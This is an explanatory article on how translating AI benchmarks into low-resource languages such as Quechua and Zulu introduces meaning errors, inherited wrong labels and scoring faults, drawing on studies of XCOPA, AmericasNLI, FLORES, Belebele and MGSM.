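# Translated AI benchmarks and the biases they introduce in low-resource languages

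## What is a translated benchmark, and why are so many tests built this way?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which developers and researchers use to score AI models. Each question, together with its answer options and correct answer, is called an item. The score is usually the percentage of items the model answers correctly. A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice items on academic subjects.

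A translated benchmark is a test made by translating an existing benchmark, often an English one, so that researchers can test a model in another language. In a natively written benchmark, by contrast, people write the items in the language under test from the start. Psychologists have long translated tests too. *Translating Tests* (van de Vijver and Hambleton, 1996) described an international school study with tests in over 30 languages and warned that a literal translation is seldom enough.

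The difficulties are greatest in low-resource languages. A low-resource language has little digital text, few language tools and few available professional translators, however many people speak it. *AmericasNLI* (Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues, 2021) reports around 8 to 10 million speakers of Quechua, a family of Indigenous languages of the Andes, but Quechua is still low-resource. Zulu, one of the main languages of South Africa, is also low-resource.

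### One item, from English to Quechua

*XCOPA* (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020) translated an English benchmark of everyday cause and effect into 11 languages, including Eastern Apurímac Quechua. Each item has a premise, a question about its cause or result, and two possible answers.

| Part of the item | English | Quechua | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | The girl found a bug in her cereal. | Sipasqa cereal mikhunanpi kuruta tarirqan. | Rewritten |
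| Question type | Result | Result | Copied |
| Choice 1 | She poured milk in the bowl. | Payqa pukunman ñuqñuta churakurqan. | Rewritten |
| Choice 2 | She lost her appetite. | Payqa manam mikhuyta munarqanchu. | Rewritten |
| Correct answer | Choice 2 | Choice 2 | Copied |

The translator wrote three new sentences. They paraphrased the English expression in choice 2, so the Quechua literally means that she did not want to eat. They left the word "cereal" unchanged, next to a Quechua word for food.

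The Quechua item keeps the correct answer from the English item. This answer is an inherited label, because nobody decides again, on the Quechua text, which choice is right. The XCOPA translators did pick an answer for each item, but they did so from the English text, before translating it. The Quechua translator's picks matched the majority of the 11 translators on 94.8% of the 500 test items, the lowest rate of any language. For the other 26 or so items, the team used the majority's answer, left the translation unchanged and marked the item as disputed. Ponti and colleagues traced most such disagreements to ambiguity in the English items.

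Developers who use a machine translator put the same division of labor in its instructions. The prompt for *MuBench* (2025), a collection of benchmarks in 61 languages, told the model to keep the option letters A to D and not to hint at the correct answer. For a set of Bengali benchmarks, *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) describes a prompt that told the model to preserve the answer values and a program that then compared the answer keys. This comparison can confirm that the answer key did not change, but not that it is still correct in Bengali.

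### Four ways to make a translated benchmark

Professional translation is the most careful method and usually the most expensive. Ponti and colleagues hired one selected translator per language after a trial with crowdworkers produced poor translations. The translators earned £15 an hour on average and took 12 to 20 hours to translate 600 items, or £180 to £300 per language. OpenAI commissioned professional translations of the test set of MMLU, which has more than twenty times as many items, many of them specialized. According to *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), these translations cover 14 languages. Professional translations can also have defects. An audit in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) compared several benchmarks in six languages and found most of the defects in OpenAI's translated MMLU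 items, mainly in the answer options.

Machine translation lets developers build translated benchmarks without human translators. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) examined EU20, a set of five benchmarks translated into 20 European languages with the translation service DeepL. ChatGPT translated the Okapi benchmarks into 26 languages. The Bengali project mentioned above translated 20 benchmarks for about $200.

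Machine translation with post-editing lies between these two routes. A machine writes the draft and a person corrects it. *PluraMath* (2026) gives BenchMAX and MMLU-ProX as recent examples, and MMLU-ProX includes Zulu among its 29 languages. The amount of correction varies widely. Global MMLU covers 42 languages with drafts from Google Translate, but people corrected only about 20% of the machine-translated text (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, *Recovered in Translation*, 2026). The route can also differ between languages in the same dataset. Native speakers may have produced most of a dataset, while a machine translated a language added in a later release. For this reason, *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audits each language of a dataset separately.

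Pivot translation, which goes through a third language, is the usual choice for Quechua. *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* (2024) explains that most digital resources for Quechua are in Spanish. Translators between Spanish and Quechua are also easier to find than translators from English. AmericasNLI, a benchmark in ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, was translated through Spanish. Each item has two sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one item, the English sentences are "And he said, Mama, I'm home" and "He told his mom he had gotten home", and the label is that the first implies the second. The Spanish version of the first sentence has *estoy en casa*, "I am at home", and the Quechua version likewise gives only his location. The label stayed the same in both translations, although it depends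 on the arrival that only the English phrase announces.

The pivot also affected which items were included in the benchmark. Some translators reported that speakers often switch to Spanish for certain topics, so Ebrahimi and colleagues selected only conversations, letters and telephone calls, which they judged relatively easy to translate.

### Whole items or separate parts

Developers can translate a test item as a whole or translate the question and each option separately. Separate translation is simple to program, and Global MMLU used it, but it causes problems when the options complete an unfinished sentence in the question. *UrduBench* (Shafique, Mehboob and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item that begins "The sun is responsible for". Translated without the question, the options became full Urdu statements such as "children are growing up", which do not fit after those words.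 The team therefore joined the question and its options before translation and used a program to split them again afterwards.

Translating the question and options separately can also reveal the answer. Yukhymenko and colleagues describe items whose options contain adjectives with masculine or feminine endings. If only one ending agrees with the noun in the question, a model can choose by grammar without reasoning. Two different options may also become the same expression in the new language. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) cites this risk as a reason to translate the entire item in one request.

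Yukhymenko and colleagues retranslated four benchmarks, keeping each question together with its options. Mid-sized models scored higher on the new versions than on the existing translations, by an average of 3.42 points on Winogrande, a sentence-completion test, and 0.94 points on MMLU. Translating questions and options together explains only part of the gain, because the team also used newer translation models and several rounds of selection. The languages were Ukrainian, Turkish, Greek and five others from Eastern and Southern Europe, all of which have more resources than Quechua.

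The same problem is likely in Zulu because of its grammar. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) prints a Zulu MMLU-ProX item about job training that begins with an unfinished sentence about younger workers, *izisebenzi ezisencane*. The verbs that open the answer options carry the prefix *zi-*, which agrees with *izisebenzi*. A translator who saw an option without the opening sentence would not know which noun the verb referred to, and could easily choose *ba-*, the usual prefix for people.

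### How common the practice is

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audits 51 multilingual benchmarks, which together contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. The researchers used an AI model to extract the details of each benchmark, then checked them by hand. Of the dataset-language pairs (one dataset in one language), 56% are translations from English, 36% are natively written and 8% are partly adapted.

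The benchmarks cover many languages, but many of those languages have few tests. The audit reports that 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, although it also gives their number as 48 out of 219, which would be 22%. Either way, dozens of languages have only one dataset, so there is no second result that could reveal a fault in its translation. Most of the 160 low-resource languages have tests for one to three kinds of task, compared with a median of 14 for the ten languages with the most resources. The sample includes only two Quechuan languages.

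Datasets for Europe and East Asia rely on translation the most, and those for Sub-Saharan Africa the least. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute the African result partly to IrokoBench, a benchmark for 16 African languages that they treat as made from scratch. But IrokoBench includes AfriMMLU, which *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) describes as an adaptation of MMLU, so the result may overstate the share of native writing in African datasets.

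### The case for translation

The main argument for translating a benchmark is that it makes comparisons between languages more controlled. If a model scores 80% on an English test and 60% on a natively written Zulu test, the Zulu test may contain harder questions or different topics. Parallel items, which are versions of the same item in several languages, keep the topic constant and start from the same difficulty. Ebrahimi and colleagues translated existing items instead of writing new ones for this reason. Psychologists face the same choice, and van de Vijver and Hambleton observe that researchers who assemble a new test for a culture usually give up comparing average scores.

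*PluraMath* attributes the dominance of translation to the high cost of collecting native data. Translation also lets developers reuse the English answer key and often the scoring program, which is useful when the test took specialists months to design.

For many languages, the realistic alternative to a translated test is no test. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) tracks models in the 100 most widely spoken languages and uses Google Translate to fill gaps in test coverage, although it acknowledges that human translation is better for the purpose. AmericasNLI tested sentence meaning in its ten languages when research on such languages dealt almost entirely with grammar and word-level tasks. Its results were informative even though it was translated through a pivot language. A multilingual model that had never trained on these languages averaged 38.5%, compared with about 33% for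 always choosing the same label.

These arguments are strong, so translation is likely to remain common. But Uppadhyay and colleagues find that the datasets that cover the most languages contain the most translation and the least local culture.

### What a comparison of two scores assumes

Anyone who sets a Zulu score beside an English score and reads the difference as a difference in the model makes three assumptions.

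The Zulu items must have the same meaning as the English ones, or the inherited labels may be wrong, and they must also be equally difficult. Even a faithful translation can change an item's difficulty, since a common English word may have only a rare or technical equivalent. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) estimated the difficulty of each item from the answers of about 100 models and found that these estimates agreed only partially between language versions of the same benchmark. Swahili, a Bantu language like Zulu, stood out from the rest.

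Finally, the two versions must test the same ability. A mathematics question in English tests mathematics because the model reads English well, but the Zulu version may test mathematics, Zulu, or both. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) analyzed wrong answers on a multilingual mathematics test and a knowledge test and found that most came from faulty reasoning or missing facts, not from misread questions. This suggests that the scores measure little language skill. In a language that the model barely reads, misreading could cause a much larger share of the errors.

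### Four parts of a score gap

When these assumptions fail, the gap between an English score and a Zulu score contains more than the model's weakness in Zulu. It helps to sort the possible causes into four parts:

- Weaker ability in the language: the model fails on a fair and correct item that it would solve in English.
- Translation errors: the item has lost its meaning or its correct answer.
- Scoring faults: the model's answer is correct, but the scoring program rejects it, for instance because it expects an English date format.
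- Wording that makes items easier: the translation contains a clue that the English lacks.

Easier wording has the opposite effect to the other three and hides part of the gap. Van de Vijver and Hambleton give the example of a school test question that asked where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish version said "swimming feet", which gave away the answer, the sea.

Suppose a model scores 80% in English and 65% in Zulu. If translation errors lowered the Zulu score by 8 points, scoring faults lowered it by 2 and easier wording raised it by 5, then weaker ability accounts for 10 of the 15 points. These numbers are invented to illustrate four categories for sorting the evidence. In practice the four effects do not add up neatly, because the damage from a translation error depends on the model. A strong model can sometimes guess what a bad translation was meant to say.

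*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) measured three of the four parts for one model. The benchmark tests AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and a calendar, and was machine-translated from English into ten languages. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks in English and 73.6% on average in the other languages. The researchers used an AI system to compare failed runs with successful English runs of the same task and assign a cause to each failure. They attributed 55% of the gap to the model, 35% to translation defects and 10% to scoring faults. Five people reviewed 140 of these decisions and agreed with 128.

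The share of failures caused by translation depends on which failures are counted. Among tasks that the model solved in every English attempt and in no attempt in the other language, translation defects caused about 55% of the failures and the model caused 33%. The analysis covered ten widely spoken languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, so these proportions do not carry over to Quechua or Zulu, where both the machine translator and the model under test are likely to be weaker. Because the analysis began with failures, it could not detect tasks that translation had made easier.

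## What happens to the meaning of a test item in Quechua or Zulu?

When translation changes the meaning of a test item, the label inherited from the original may become wrong, or it may stay correct while the text becomes odd or harder to read. Which happens usually depends on whether a reader needs the changed words to find the answer.

The best evidence for Quechua comes from XCOPA and AmericasNLI. For Zulu it comes from FLORES, a collection of English sentences with translations into about 200 languages, which researchers use to test machine translation. The translations had passed the project's own quality checks, but Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, still found many faults. They worked on Zulu, on Hausa, a major West African language, and on Northern Sotho and Xitsonga, two other languages of South Africa.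 Native speakers with university training in computing or linguistics compared the translations with the English and corrected them. FLORES has two public parts, dev and devtest, and the reviewers changed the following numbers of sentences:

| Language | Dev (997 sentences) | Devtest (1,012 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 190 (19.1%) | 226 (22.3%) |
| Hausa | 632 (63.4%) | 70 (6.9%) |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (6.7%) | 62 (6.1%) |
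| Xitsonga | No figure | 83 (8.2%) |

The 226 Zulu sentences (22.3%) each needed at least one correction, but not necessarily to their meaning. A misspelled month counts the same as a lost name. The corrected sentences had about one edit for every four words. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) describes a finer method for a later edition of FLORES, in which annotators grade each faulty sentence as minor, major or critical. It covers Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani, but not Zulu.

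Comparisons between the four African languages are also imprecise. In Hausa, reviewers made light changes to most of the dev sentences and heavy changes to a few of the devtest sentences. They may have left minor faults in the devtest sentences uncorrected.

### Missing concepts

American English speakers wrote the original items of XCOPA, and some items mention things that are unfamiliar elsewhere. Ponti and colleagues list bowling balls, parking meters, mortgages and judges' gavels, as well as idioms such as putting a caller on hold.

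When the target language has no word for something, a translator can describe it, replace it with something similar, or borrow a foreign word. Ponti and colleagues rank description first and borrowing last in their analysis, but the detailed guidelines in their appendix put borrowing first if most speakers understand the loanword. The Quechua translator's use of "cereal", which is also the Spanish word, fits the appendix's ranking.

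Borrowing a word keeps the original object in the item but assumes that the reader knows it. This matters little in the item about the bug, because the Quechua word for food next to "cereal" provides enough context.

A translator who describes an object instead of naming it can give away part of the answer. Suppose a parking meter runs out in a test item, and the correct result is that the driver gets a fine. If the translator describes the meter as a machine that drivers must pay to park on the street, the translation includes the rule that an English reader had to know.

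The Tamil and Haitian Creole translators replaced "faucet" with "pipe", a different object that works in a story about a leak but less well in one where somebody turns on the water. The guidelines therefore allowed a replacement only if it could play a similar part in the cause and effect.

Translating the bug item into Quechua also introduced a repeated root. The Quechua premise contains *mikhunanpi* and the correct choice contains *mikhuyta*, both built on *mikhu-*, "eat". The English premise and correct choice, "She lost her appetite", share no content words. A model could therefore choose the right Quechua answer just because it repeats part of the premise. The guidelines included an instruction to preserve repetitions from the English, such as "hamburger" in both premise and choices, but none to avoid creating new ones. One item cannot show how often translation creates such repetitions.

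### When the reader needs American customs

Even a perfect translation cannot fix an item whose answer depends on a local custom. One XCOPA premise is "The judge pounded the gavel", and the model must choose whether this happened because the courtroom broke into uproar or because the jury announced its verdict. A reader who knows that American judges use the gavel to restore order will choose the uproar, but a reader who doesn't know this could reasonably choose the verdict.

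At least one of the 11 translators disagreed with the majority on 16 of the 100 items in XCOPA's validation set. Ponti and colleagues traced two of these disagreements to cultural knowledge. The other 14 items were ambiguous in English too. In one of those, a detective reveals an anomaly in a case, and the two possible results are that he finalizes his theory or scraps it.

Ponti and colleagues examined only the validation disputes, so the reasons for the Quechua translator's low agreement with the majority on the test set are unknown. On the validation set, the translator agreed with the majority on 98% of the items, which was middling among the 11 languages. Translators chose their answers from the English text, so agreement measures how one person read the English and is weak evidence of the quality of the Quechua.

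In the disputed items, a translator who thought choice 1 was correct may also have worded the Quechua to fit choice 1, and that wording stayed when the team set the answer to choice 2. To test this policy, Ponti and colleagues asked four Italian speakers to answer the Italian items. Their agreement score was 0.917 on the test set, where 1 is perfect agreement, which was about the same as among the 11 translators. This supports the policy for Italian, but the team reported no such test for Quechua, which had only one translator.

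### Names translated as ordinary words

The clearest Zulu example in FLORES is a sentence about a protest that "moved up Whitehall", a street in London. In the Zulu translation, the protesters go to *Odongeni Olumhlophe*, roughly "the white wall". The reviewers restored the name as *e-Whitehall*, with the prefix that Zulu requires for a place.

An error like this affects only some questions. The passage still contains the answer to a question about when the protesters set off, but not to one about which street they took, unless the person who translated the options made the same mistake.

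Translation can also give one organization two names in the same sentence, as in a Hausa example. In the English sentence, the charity Komen disqualified the organization Planned Parenthood because of an investigation into Planned Parenthood's spending. The Hausa translator turned the name into words for "planned parents", first as *Iyayen Tsararru* and later as *Tsararren Iyaye*. A reader could take these for two different groups, and the reason for the disqualification would then be unclear.

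Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that many of the Hausa translations were machine-generated. Few sentences exactly matched Google Translate's output, but several of the wrong word choices were the same. The researchers did not report this suspicion for Zulu.

### Borrowed and inconsistent terms

Translators of FLORES could often choose between an English word, an adapted English word and a standard term in their own language. The Zulu translations refer to the first month as "January", *uJanuwari* and *uMasingana*, and to Spain as both "Spain" and *Speyini*. The reviewers used *uMasingana* throughout.

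Such variation changes what an item tests when the passage uses one word for a month and the question uses another, even though it does not make either sentence false. The model must then know that the two words mean the same month, so an item meant to test comprehension of the passage also tests vocabulary. When the passage and question use the same word, a model can find the right sentence by matching it, even without knowing what it means.

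The best term is not always obvious. In Northern Sotho, the reviewers replaced *pabamente*, from "pavement", with native terms such as *tselanathoko*. For "college", they replaced *colleje* with *kholetšhe*, which is also borrowed but is the standard spelling. The standard term may not be the one most people use. Speakers of the AmericasNLI languages switch to Spanish for some topics, so a purely native term could be correct but unfamiliar to them.

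A wrong or missing term can do more damage than a borrowed one. The Hausa translation of a sentence explaining that suits are standard business attire begins with a phrase meaning roughly "clothes of one color", so a question about what to wear to the office would have a different answer. In Northern Sotho, the translator left "scientific" out of a mention of scientific tools, removing the detail a question would most likely test.

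### Tense and the order of events

XCOPA depends on the order of events, since a cause must come before its result. The English sentences are all in the simple past or past continuous and do not state this order, so the reader learns which event came first only from whether the question asks for a cause or a result. In "My eyes became red and puffy", with the choices "I was sobbing" and "I was laughing", the verbs do not show that the sobbing came first.

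Ponti and colleagues therefore told translators to preserve the order and duration of events. The Quechua translator of the bug item used the same past-tense ending, *-rqa*, on all three main verbs, which leaves the order of events as ambiguous as it is in English.

Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Mandarin have no grammatical tense, so one Chinese sentence in XCOPA can mean either "I want to conserve energy" or "I wanted to conserve energy". A translator into Italian must choose between two past tenses, depending on whether the effects of the event still last.

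Zulu is not in XCOPA, but it would pose a similar problem because its verbs distinguish a recent past from a remote one. If a translator put the premise in the recent past and only one of the two possible causes in the remote past, the grammar would mark that cause as the earlier event. This could reveal the answer or make the wrong choice look right.

The reviewers of FLORES found Zulu verbs in the wrong tense or form. Abdulmumin and colleagues do not count these errors separately, so it is not known how many changed the time of an event.

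### Wrong agreement and who did what

Zulu nouns belong to classes, and the words that go with a noun carry a matching prefix. The sentence about Whitehall also contained an agreement error. It began with *Ngawo-11:29*, "at 11:29", where Zulu time expressions require *Ngabo-11:29*. A Zulu reader would notice the mistake at once but still understand the time, so the answer to a question about it would not change.

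A wrong prefix on a verb can be more serious. A Zulu verb can stand without a separate subject, and its prefix may then be the only sign of who is acting. If the prefix matches the wrong noun, the sentence attributes the action to another person or thing in the passage.

The clearest case of such a mix-up in the corrected data comes from Northern Sotho. An English sentence mentions the birth of a girl, Nadia, by Caesarean section, but the translation implied that Nadia was both the baby and the patient. Abdulmumin and colleagues do not say whether a prefix caused the error. If a question asked "Who had the operation?", the label inherited from English would be the mother, while the translated passage would point to Nadia.

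Translation can also change grammatical number. The Xitsonga reviewers found singular and plural forms used arbitrarily, such as *mutirhi* ("worker") and *vatirhi* ("workers"). This matters only when the answer depends on whether there was one worker or several.

### Sentences translated one at a time

The translators of AmericasNLI worked on each sentence separately. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose this method so that translators would not carry information from the first sentence of an item into the second. They acknowledge that the method can also break the relation between the two sentences, which the label describes.

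The Quechua version of the item about the son who comes home has a small inconsistency of this kind. The first sentence contains *wasipim*, "in the house", and the second contains *wasinman*, "to his house". The Spanish has *en casa* and *a casa*, neither of which specifies an owner, so the "his" in the second sentence is the translator's addition. Many speakers would probably understand both words as "home", but a strict reader could ask whether the two sentences are about the same house.

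To check how often labels still held after translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave one annotator 450 items in Bribri, an Indigenous language of Costa Rica, and the same items in English and Spanish. The annotator chose the original label for 76.4% of the Bribri items, 81.8% of the English ones and 71.6% of the Spanish ones. Even in English, before any translation, the annotator disagreed with almost a fifth of the original labels.

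With 450 items, each figure is uncertain by about four percentage points, and all three depend on one person's judgment. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that translation into Bribri had little effect on the labels, but they do not extend this conclusion to the other nine languages. The low Spanish figure is a particular concern for Quechua, because the Quechua translator also worked from the Spanish. Nobody on the team rechecked the Quechua labels.

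### Which Quechua, and which spelling?

Quechua is a family of languages and dialects, so a benchmark has to use one of them. AmericasNLI uses Ayacucho Quechua, a southern variety that speakers in other regions can also understand. XCOPA uses Eastern Apurímac Quechua. A model's scores on the two benchmarks can therefore differ partly because of the variety used.

Quechua vocabulary and grammar vary between communities. *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* gives *allku* and *ashko* as words for "dog", and *-pas* and *-pis* as forms of the ending for "also". The ending *-mi*, which marks how certain the speaker is or how they know something, is common in the Peruvian variety that the paper studies and almost absent from many Bolivian ones. This ending appears in AmericasNLI, shortened to *-m* in words such as *wasipim*. A Bolivian reader may understand a sentence that uses it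 but still find the sentence foreign.

Spelling also varies. The Quechua word for "sweet" or "delicious" can be written *miski* or *misk'i*. Ebrahimi and colleagues left out the apostrophe and the five-vowel spelling used in other regions. This keeps two spellings of one word from confusing a model within the test, but it also favors models whose training texts follow the same standard. A model that learned mainly from texts with apostrophes may fail on words that it would recognize with the apostrophe.

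Such surface details can affect machine translation. According to *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026), Quechua data contained stray spaces inside words, as in *ch aypiqa*. Removing them and standardizing the text substantially raised translation scores based on overlapping characters. This result mostly concerns spacing in translation, so it makes an effect of spelling on question answering plausible but does not measure it.

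Ebrahimi and colleagues included only everyday genres in AmericasNLI, which avoided many of the missing concepts that caused problems in XCOPA and probably kept some labels valid. But this also means that a good score is evidence of a model's ability in everyday Quechua, not in the language of courts, schools or government offices.

These choices still affect results. *La Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks models for Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America, uses AmericasNLI as one of its Quechua tests.

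### How errors in FLORES reach other tests

Developers reuse translated text, so an error in one dataset can spread to another. *The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a reading test in 122 language variants, including Zulu, Hausa, Northern Sotho and Xitsonga, but not Quechua. Each item has a short passage, a question and four options. The team commissioned 900 questions in English and human translations of them, but took almost all the translated passages unchanged from the FLORES dataset.

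Belebele has 488 passages with an average of 4.1 sentences, or about 2,000 sentences in total. Bandarkar and colleagues took them only from the two public parts of FLORES, which together have 2,009. Belebele must therefore contain nearly all of the 416 Zulu sentences that the reviewers later corrected, very probably including the one about Whitehall. If the faulty sentences were spread evenly, about six in ten Zulu passages would contain at least one. The true share is lower if they cluster in certain passages, and many of the faults are too small to affect any question.

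The translators of the questions could not correct the passages. They were instructed to follow the passage's wording for names, dates and units, even where they disagreed with it. In a Hungarian example from Bandarkar and colleagues, the passage uses the spelling "Jesus", so the questions had to use it too, although the Hungarian spelling is "Jézus".

Under this rule, a Zulu question about Whitehall would have to repeat the passage's phrase for a white wall. A model could still answer by matching the phrase, so the score would not reveal that the passage no longer mentions a London street. If the question used the correct name, the model would have to guess that Whitehall and the white wall are the same place. The rule keeps items answerable despite errors in names, but it cannot help when the passage gives the wrong facts, as in the sentence about Nadia.

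Translators working with Bandarkar and colleagues reported faults in FLORES, especially in lower-resource languages. The team considered these faults rare and settled the wording of the affected questions case by case with the translation company.

Abdulmumin and colleagues published their corrected sentences the following year, but no corrected Zulu version of Belebele appears to exist. Inserting the new sentences into the old benchmark would not be enough, because a question written to match the old passage could still mention the white wall where the corrected passage has *e-Whitehall*. Someone who knows Zulu would have to recheck each question and its options.

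### Long words and separate options

Quechua and Zulu are agglutinating languages, which build long words from many small parts, each with its own meaning or grammatical function. The Zulu word *Ngiyabazi* means "I know them", with subject, verb and object in one word. English and Hausa use three words for the same sentence. Because of this difference, questions and options are especially likely to clash when they are translated separately.

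An English item might begin "I want" and have "to eat" as its correct option. *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* breaks the Quechua for "I want to eat", *mikhuyta munani*, into its parts: *mikhu-* is "eat", *-y* makes it "to eat", *-ta* marks it as the object, and *munani* is "I want".

| Part of the item | English | Quechua, pieces translated separately | Quechua, sentence translated whole |
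|---|---|---|---|
| Question | I want | munani | munani |
| Correct option | to eat | mikhuy | mikhuyta |
| Result | I want to eat | munani mikhuy | mikhuyta munani |

When the option is translated separately, it lacks *-ta*, because the translator can't tell from the English phrase "to eat" that it will be the object of another verb. The benchmark's program also puts the option after *munani* instead of before it. *Mikhuy* on its own can be a command, so a reader may understand the result as "I want. Eat!" Adding *-ta* to only the correct option would give the answer away.

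Some items of this kind have no good Zulu translation. An English question can begin "I know" and offer "them" as an option. In Zulu, "I know them" is one word, *Ngiyabazi*, and the part that means "them", *-ba-*, is in the middle, so no option placed after the question could complete the sentence in the same way. Place names cause a milder problem. "Whitehall" is a complete option in English, but at the end of a Zulu sentence about where the protesters went, it must become *e-Whitehall*.

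The format of the benchmark determines how often these clashes occur. The choices in XCOPA and the sentence pairs in AmericasNLI are complete sentences, so a translator can give every word its proper endings. Belebele's translators could see the passage while translating the questions and options. Clashes are most likely in MMLU-style tests, because many of their items begin with an unfinished sentence.

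## How far do translation errors lower scores?

Researchers have used two methods to measure how much translation errors lower scores. Some correct the faulty items and score the same models again. Others leave the items unchanged and statistically compare models' performance on items with and without errors.

The most thorough correction of a translated benchmark so far is of MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), a set of 250 English word problems that professional translators put into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on it, and every model scored lower in all ten languages than in English. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French. French has far more digital text than Swahili, and most of the other models also did badly in French, so the Google team began to suspect that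 the test was flawed.

### How the team found faulty items

Checking every item by hand would have been slow and expensive, so Peter and colleagues used the models to find the faults:

1. They gave each translated problem to several models.
2. When most of the strong models failed a problem, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again from English.
3. They used Gemini to check that the new translation kept all the relevant facts.
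4. They gave the new version to the models. If the models still failed, the team repeated the process or, where the English was ambiguous, reworded the original as well.

One German translation changed a question about how many girls are not in the girl scouts to how many are. Another changed an orange that costs 5 less than a watermelon to one that costs 5 times less. In a third problem, glasses cost $5 each, but "every second glass" costs 60% of that price. The German translator wrote "each additional glass", so ten glasses would cost $32 instead of $40.

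These German sentences all make sense, so a reader who sees only the German has no reason to doubt them. A model that reads the German and calculates correctly is marked wrong, because its answer is compared with the label for the original English problem.

### Faults that began in English

The team also changed 22 of the 250 English problems. In one, Adrien earns $40,000, which is described as 30% more than Lylah earns, but the expected answer is correct only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien, which is a different amount. Most of the other changes dealt with ambiguity. One problem asks how long it takes to prepare 60 potatoes without specifying minutes or seconds. In another, a girl collects "2 times more shells" than the day before, which can mean twice as many or three times as many. A translator may have to choose one meaning, and can easily choose the one that doesn't match the answer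 key.

*AdaMame* (2026), a paper on training models to reason in several languages, lists 22 to 52 changed problems per language. Some of the changes in each translation probably follow from the changes to the English, so these counts overstate translation errors.

Wrong answer keys can spread in the same way. In *Discovered Problems in PolyMath Dataset*, dardem reported three English items with incorrect answers in PolyMath, another multilingual math benchmark, and found the same errors in its other languages. These errors lower scores in every language, including English, so they have little effect on the gaps between languages.

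### Correct answers that the program misread

Some of the lost points came from scoring errors rather than the translations. Peter and colleagues first used a scoring program from the website Kaggle that looks for the word "Answer" in the language of the test and reads the number after it. The program deleted commas and treated a dot as a decimal point, as in English. A model answering in French may write two thousand as "2.000", which the program read as 2.

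Peter and colleagues' new program takes the last number in the response, drops a final ",00" or ".00", and ignores any other commas and dots. This works for MGSM because its answers are whole numbers. On a test with decimal answers, it could turn 2.5 into 25, and Peter and colleagues warn that it should be revised before being used on other tests. A Zulu test could have the original problem, since South Africa officially uses a decimal comma.

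In Bengali, models often wrote answers in Bengali numerals, which the old scoring program did not match to the answer key. Converting the numerals raised the score of Google's mid-sized Gemma 3 27B from 45.2% to 86.4% without changing the questions.

Peter and colleagues scored the models with each correction alone and with both together. The table shows the results for GPT-5 and GPT OSS 20B, a much smaller model from OpenAI.

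| Model and language | Original test and program | New program only | New program and corrected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5, Swahili | 95.2 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5, Telugu | 92.4 | 93.2 | 99.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, English | 97.6 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 81.2 |

GPT-5's French score was initially 17.6 points below its English score. Reading the numbers correctly closed 10 points of this gap. Correcting the questions then raised the French score by 8.4 points and the English score by 2.0, so only 6.4 points of the gap can be attributed to the translation. The remaining gap is 1.2 points, or three problems.

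The pattern differs between languages. The next table gives the smallest and largest gains among the 11 models, in percentage points, first from the new program and then from the corrected questions.

| Language | Gain from the new program | Further gain from corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| French | 0 to 10.0 | 7.2 to 10.0 |
| Bengali | 0 to 41.2 | 3.6 to 7.6 |
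| Swahili | 0 to 1.2 | 3.2 to 7.2 |
| Telugu (southern India) | 0 to 2.4 | 4.8 to 9.6 |

Every model scored higher on the corrected questions in every language. Scores rose more in French than in Swahili, so translations into a high-resource language are not necessarily better than those into a low-resource one, even when professionals translate.

### What remained for weaker models

GPT-5 solved 246 of the 250 corrected Swahili problems, so few of them can still contain a serious fault. GPT OSS 20B solved 203 of the same problems, compared with 249 in English. The corrections narrowed its gap between English and Swahili only from 22.0 to 18.4 points, so most of the gap was a real weakness in Swahili, which Peter and colleagues class as a low-resource language. The gap for Gemma 3 12B, another small model, similarly shrank only from 13.2 to 12.0 points.

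The share of a score gap that comes from errors in the test depends heavily on the model. It was nearly all of the gap for GPT-5 in French and about a sixth for GPT OSS 20B in Swahili. Swahili has more digital text than Zulu, so models that do poorly in Swahili will probably do worse in Zulu.

### Errors that the method cannot find

The method misses every error that the strong models can correct by guessing, so the changed problems do not include every faulty one. In one German problem, the English "Tuesday" had become *Donnerstag*, "Thursday", in a sentence about how far a man walked. This makes the problem invalid, but most models worked out the intended day and gave the expected answer. Peter and colleagues found the error only when they read the problem themselves. A weaker model might not guess the right day, and would then lose a point because of the translation error.

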